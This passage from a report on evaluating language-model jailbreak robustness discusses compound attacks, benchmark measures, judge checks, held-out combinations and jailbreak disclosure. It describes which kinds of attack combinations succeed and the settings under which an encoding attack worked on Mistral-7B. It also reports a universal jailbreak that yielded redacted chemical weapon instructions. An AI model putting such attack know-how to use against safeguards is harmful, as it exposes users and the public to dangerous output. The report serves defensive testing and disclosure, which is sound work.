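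The two Qwen models failed at least one combined test on between 26 and 29 per cent of the questions where they passed all 40 single tests, although they failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests on these questions. About 90 per cent of the failures recurred when the researchers reran the tests. The models had ten times as many chances to fail with two alterations as with one, and nobody designed the alterations as attacks. Still, the result shows that a very low average failure rate can hide weaknesses spread over many requests.

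Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with 25 combined tests per question. The tester would find 53 to 57 per cent with pairwise covering arrays, 65 to 68 per cent by starting with the strongest alterations, and about 80 per cent by following an order learned from other models' failures. Jailbreak testers could likewise start with combinations that have worked on other models. But they should keep some tests for a new search, because Bugnot and colleagues found no pair of attacks that outperformed its component attacks on all three of their models.

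### Benchmarks and system cards

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe its main measure:

Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate without attacks − safe-answer rate under attack

The same judge scores both sets of answers, so a difference between judges can't cause the gap. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models received a lower safety grade under attack and that the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points. All the models had publicly available weights, and MLCommons did not name them in the results.

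The gap depends on which attacks the evaluation includes. In the invented table above, the three single techniques give an average gap of 1.5 points, while the prompt with all three gives 19.5. The model would appear highly resilient on a benchmark that contained only the single techniques.

In February 2026, MLCommons published a taxonomy that assigns each attack to exactly one category, according to how it manipulates the model. MLCommons reasonably argues that when organisations test informal collections of attacks with inconsistent labels, others can't reproduce the results and auditors can't check whether the tests covered the main threats. Fixed categories let different testers build comparable sets of attacks. MLCommons also recommends running each system with and without attacks and checking the judge separately on each family of attacks.

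Assigning each prompt to a single category loses information about combinations. If a prompt with an override, a persona and a story is classified as role play, the role-play score will mix simple personas with compound attacks, and testers won't be able to tell from the total what the other techniques added. A tester could keep the single category for auditing and also record every technique in the prompt. These labels would be as reproducible as the single category when the tester builds prompts from known parts. Prompts collected from the public would be harder to label, as the disagreement over how to classify DAN shows.

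The jailbreak figures discussed earlier from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 leave a similar gap, because they do not separate combined attacks from single ones. If a company reports only that its model refuses 90 per cent of jailbreak attempts, the other 10 per cent could be spread evenly over many techniques or come from a few combinations that nearly always work. The two cases would need very different repairs, and a table with one row per condition would show which one applies.

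### What to report

A report should give the success rate of every condition, because a single figure can mislead in either direction. The highest rate matters most for safety, while the distribution shows how hard an attacker would have to search. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes a measure of the difference between the two:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

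The sensitivity is 0 when all variants work equally well and approaches 1 when only a few work. For the seven attack conditions in the invented table, the best ASR is 20 per cent and the mean is 7.2 per cent, so the sensitivity is 0.64. Adding seven variants that never succeed would raise it to 0.82 without changing the model or the best attack. An evaluation should therefore report the full list of rates and the union coverage of all variants alongside the sensitivity.

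The same study shows that testing an attack at only one setting can miss cases where it works. Its encoding attack on Mistral-7B had two settings, the number of letters the code left unchanged and the number of worked examples in the prompt. With ten or fewer letters unchanged, the attack succeeded on 17 to 28 per cent of requests with one example and on none with two or more. A tester who tested only prompts with two examples would have concluded that these codes never work.

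Readers also need to know the budget: the number of attempts per request, the cost of the queries, the hours that experts spent, and whether anyone tuned the prompts to the model. Without this information, they can't tell whether the attacks failed because the model is resistant or because the test was too short.

People should check the judge's verdicts in every condition. This is difficult for well-defended models, which may produce no harmful answers to check. One solution is to mix in harmful answers from a model without refusal training, written in the same personas and stories. The checkers can then estimate how many successful attacks the judge misses.

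A developer should run the test twice, once on the model alone and once with all the filters in place. If the combined attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time on the model and 0.5 per cent on the full system, users are fairly well protected, but that protection depends heavily on the filters. Outside testers can usually measure only the full system, and only in the form they have access to. Timm and colleagues sent messages through the companies' programming interfaces and did not test models working as agents, so their results may not hold for products that use tools.

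### Keeping some combinations in reserve

If a developer trains a model on the combinations a tester uses, a good score may only mean that the model has learned to recognise those combinations. MLCommons' original safety benchmark has a public practice set of requests and a hidden official set for this reason. For compound attacks, the tester needs to hide combinations as well as requests.

To test whether refusal training teaches a general rule or a set of narrower habits, the tester can keep some combinations out of training. Twelve techniques make 66 pairs if order doesn't matter. The tester could give the developer 44 pairs that include every technique and reserve the other 22. Suppose the average ASR is 20 per cent on both sets before training and falls to 1 per cent on the 44. If it also falls to about 2 per cent on the reserved pairs, the model has learned something that carries over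 to new combinations, but if it falls only to 15 per cent, the model has mainly learned the examples.

A reserved combination doesn't stay secret for long, because a company can read the prompts that a tester sends to its servers, and a responsible tester will report the ones that work. FAR.AI shared its full results with the companies before publication, so any later improvement on the same combinations could come from fixes for those combinations specifically. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the published techniques they used, because companies quickly block widely shared prompts. Each round of testing therefore needs some new combinations and wordings, along with a few old ones for comparison over time.

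### Publishing results without the attacks

Developers and policymakers can learn most of what they need from an evaluation without seeing the prompts. A tester can publish the types of technique, the success rate in each condition and the judge's error rates. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers.

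Keeping the prompts secret makes the results harder to verify. Goel and colleagues recommend records for auditors that include the benchmark version, the judge's settings, and a log of prompts and answers with their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. A tester who publishes the hashes at the start can later prove to an auditor that the prompts stayed the same, without showing them to anyone else. Adding a secret random string to each prompt before calculating its hash stops outsiders from guessing a prompt and checking the guess against the published hash.

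Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that reporting a working jailbreak to the model's developer is often harder than it should be. Both have a stake in the matter, since Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak, and that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

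OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay selected researchers for weapons-related jailbreaks. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the companies judge the severity of each finding by unpublished criteria. These agreements can keep a dangerous prompt secret until the company fixes the problem, but they have no end date. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn other companies. This is a particular problem for combinations of public techniques, which may work on several companies' models.

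Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to extend this approach to other kinds of harm and to publish their criteria for severity. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and relevant government bodies at once, and let researchers publish after a limited period. Google objects that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, which take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.
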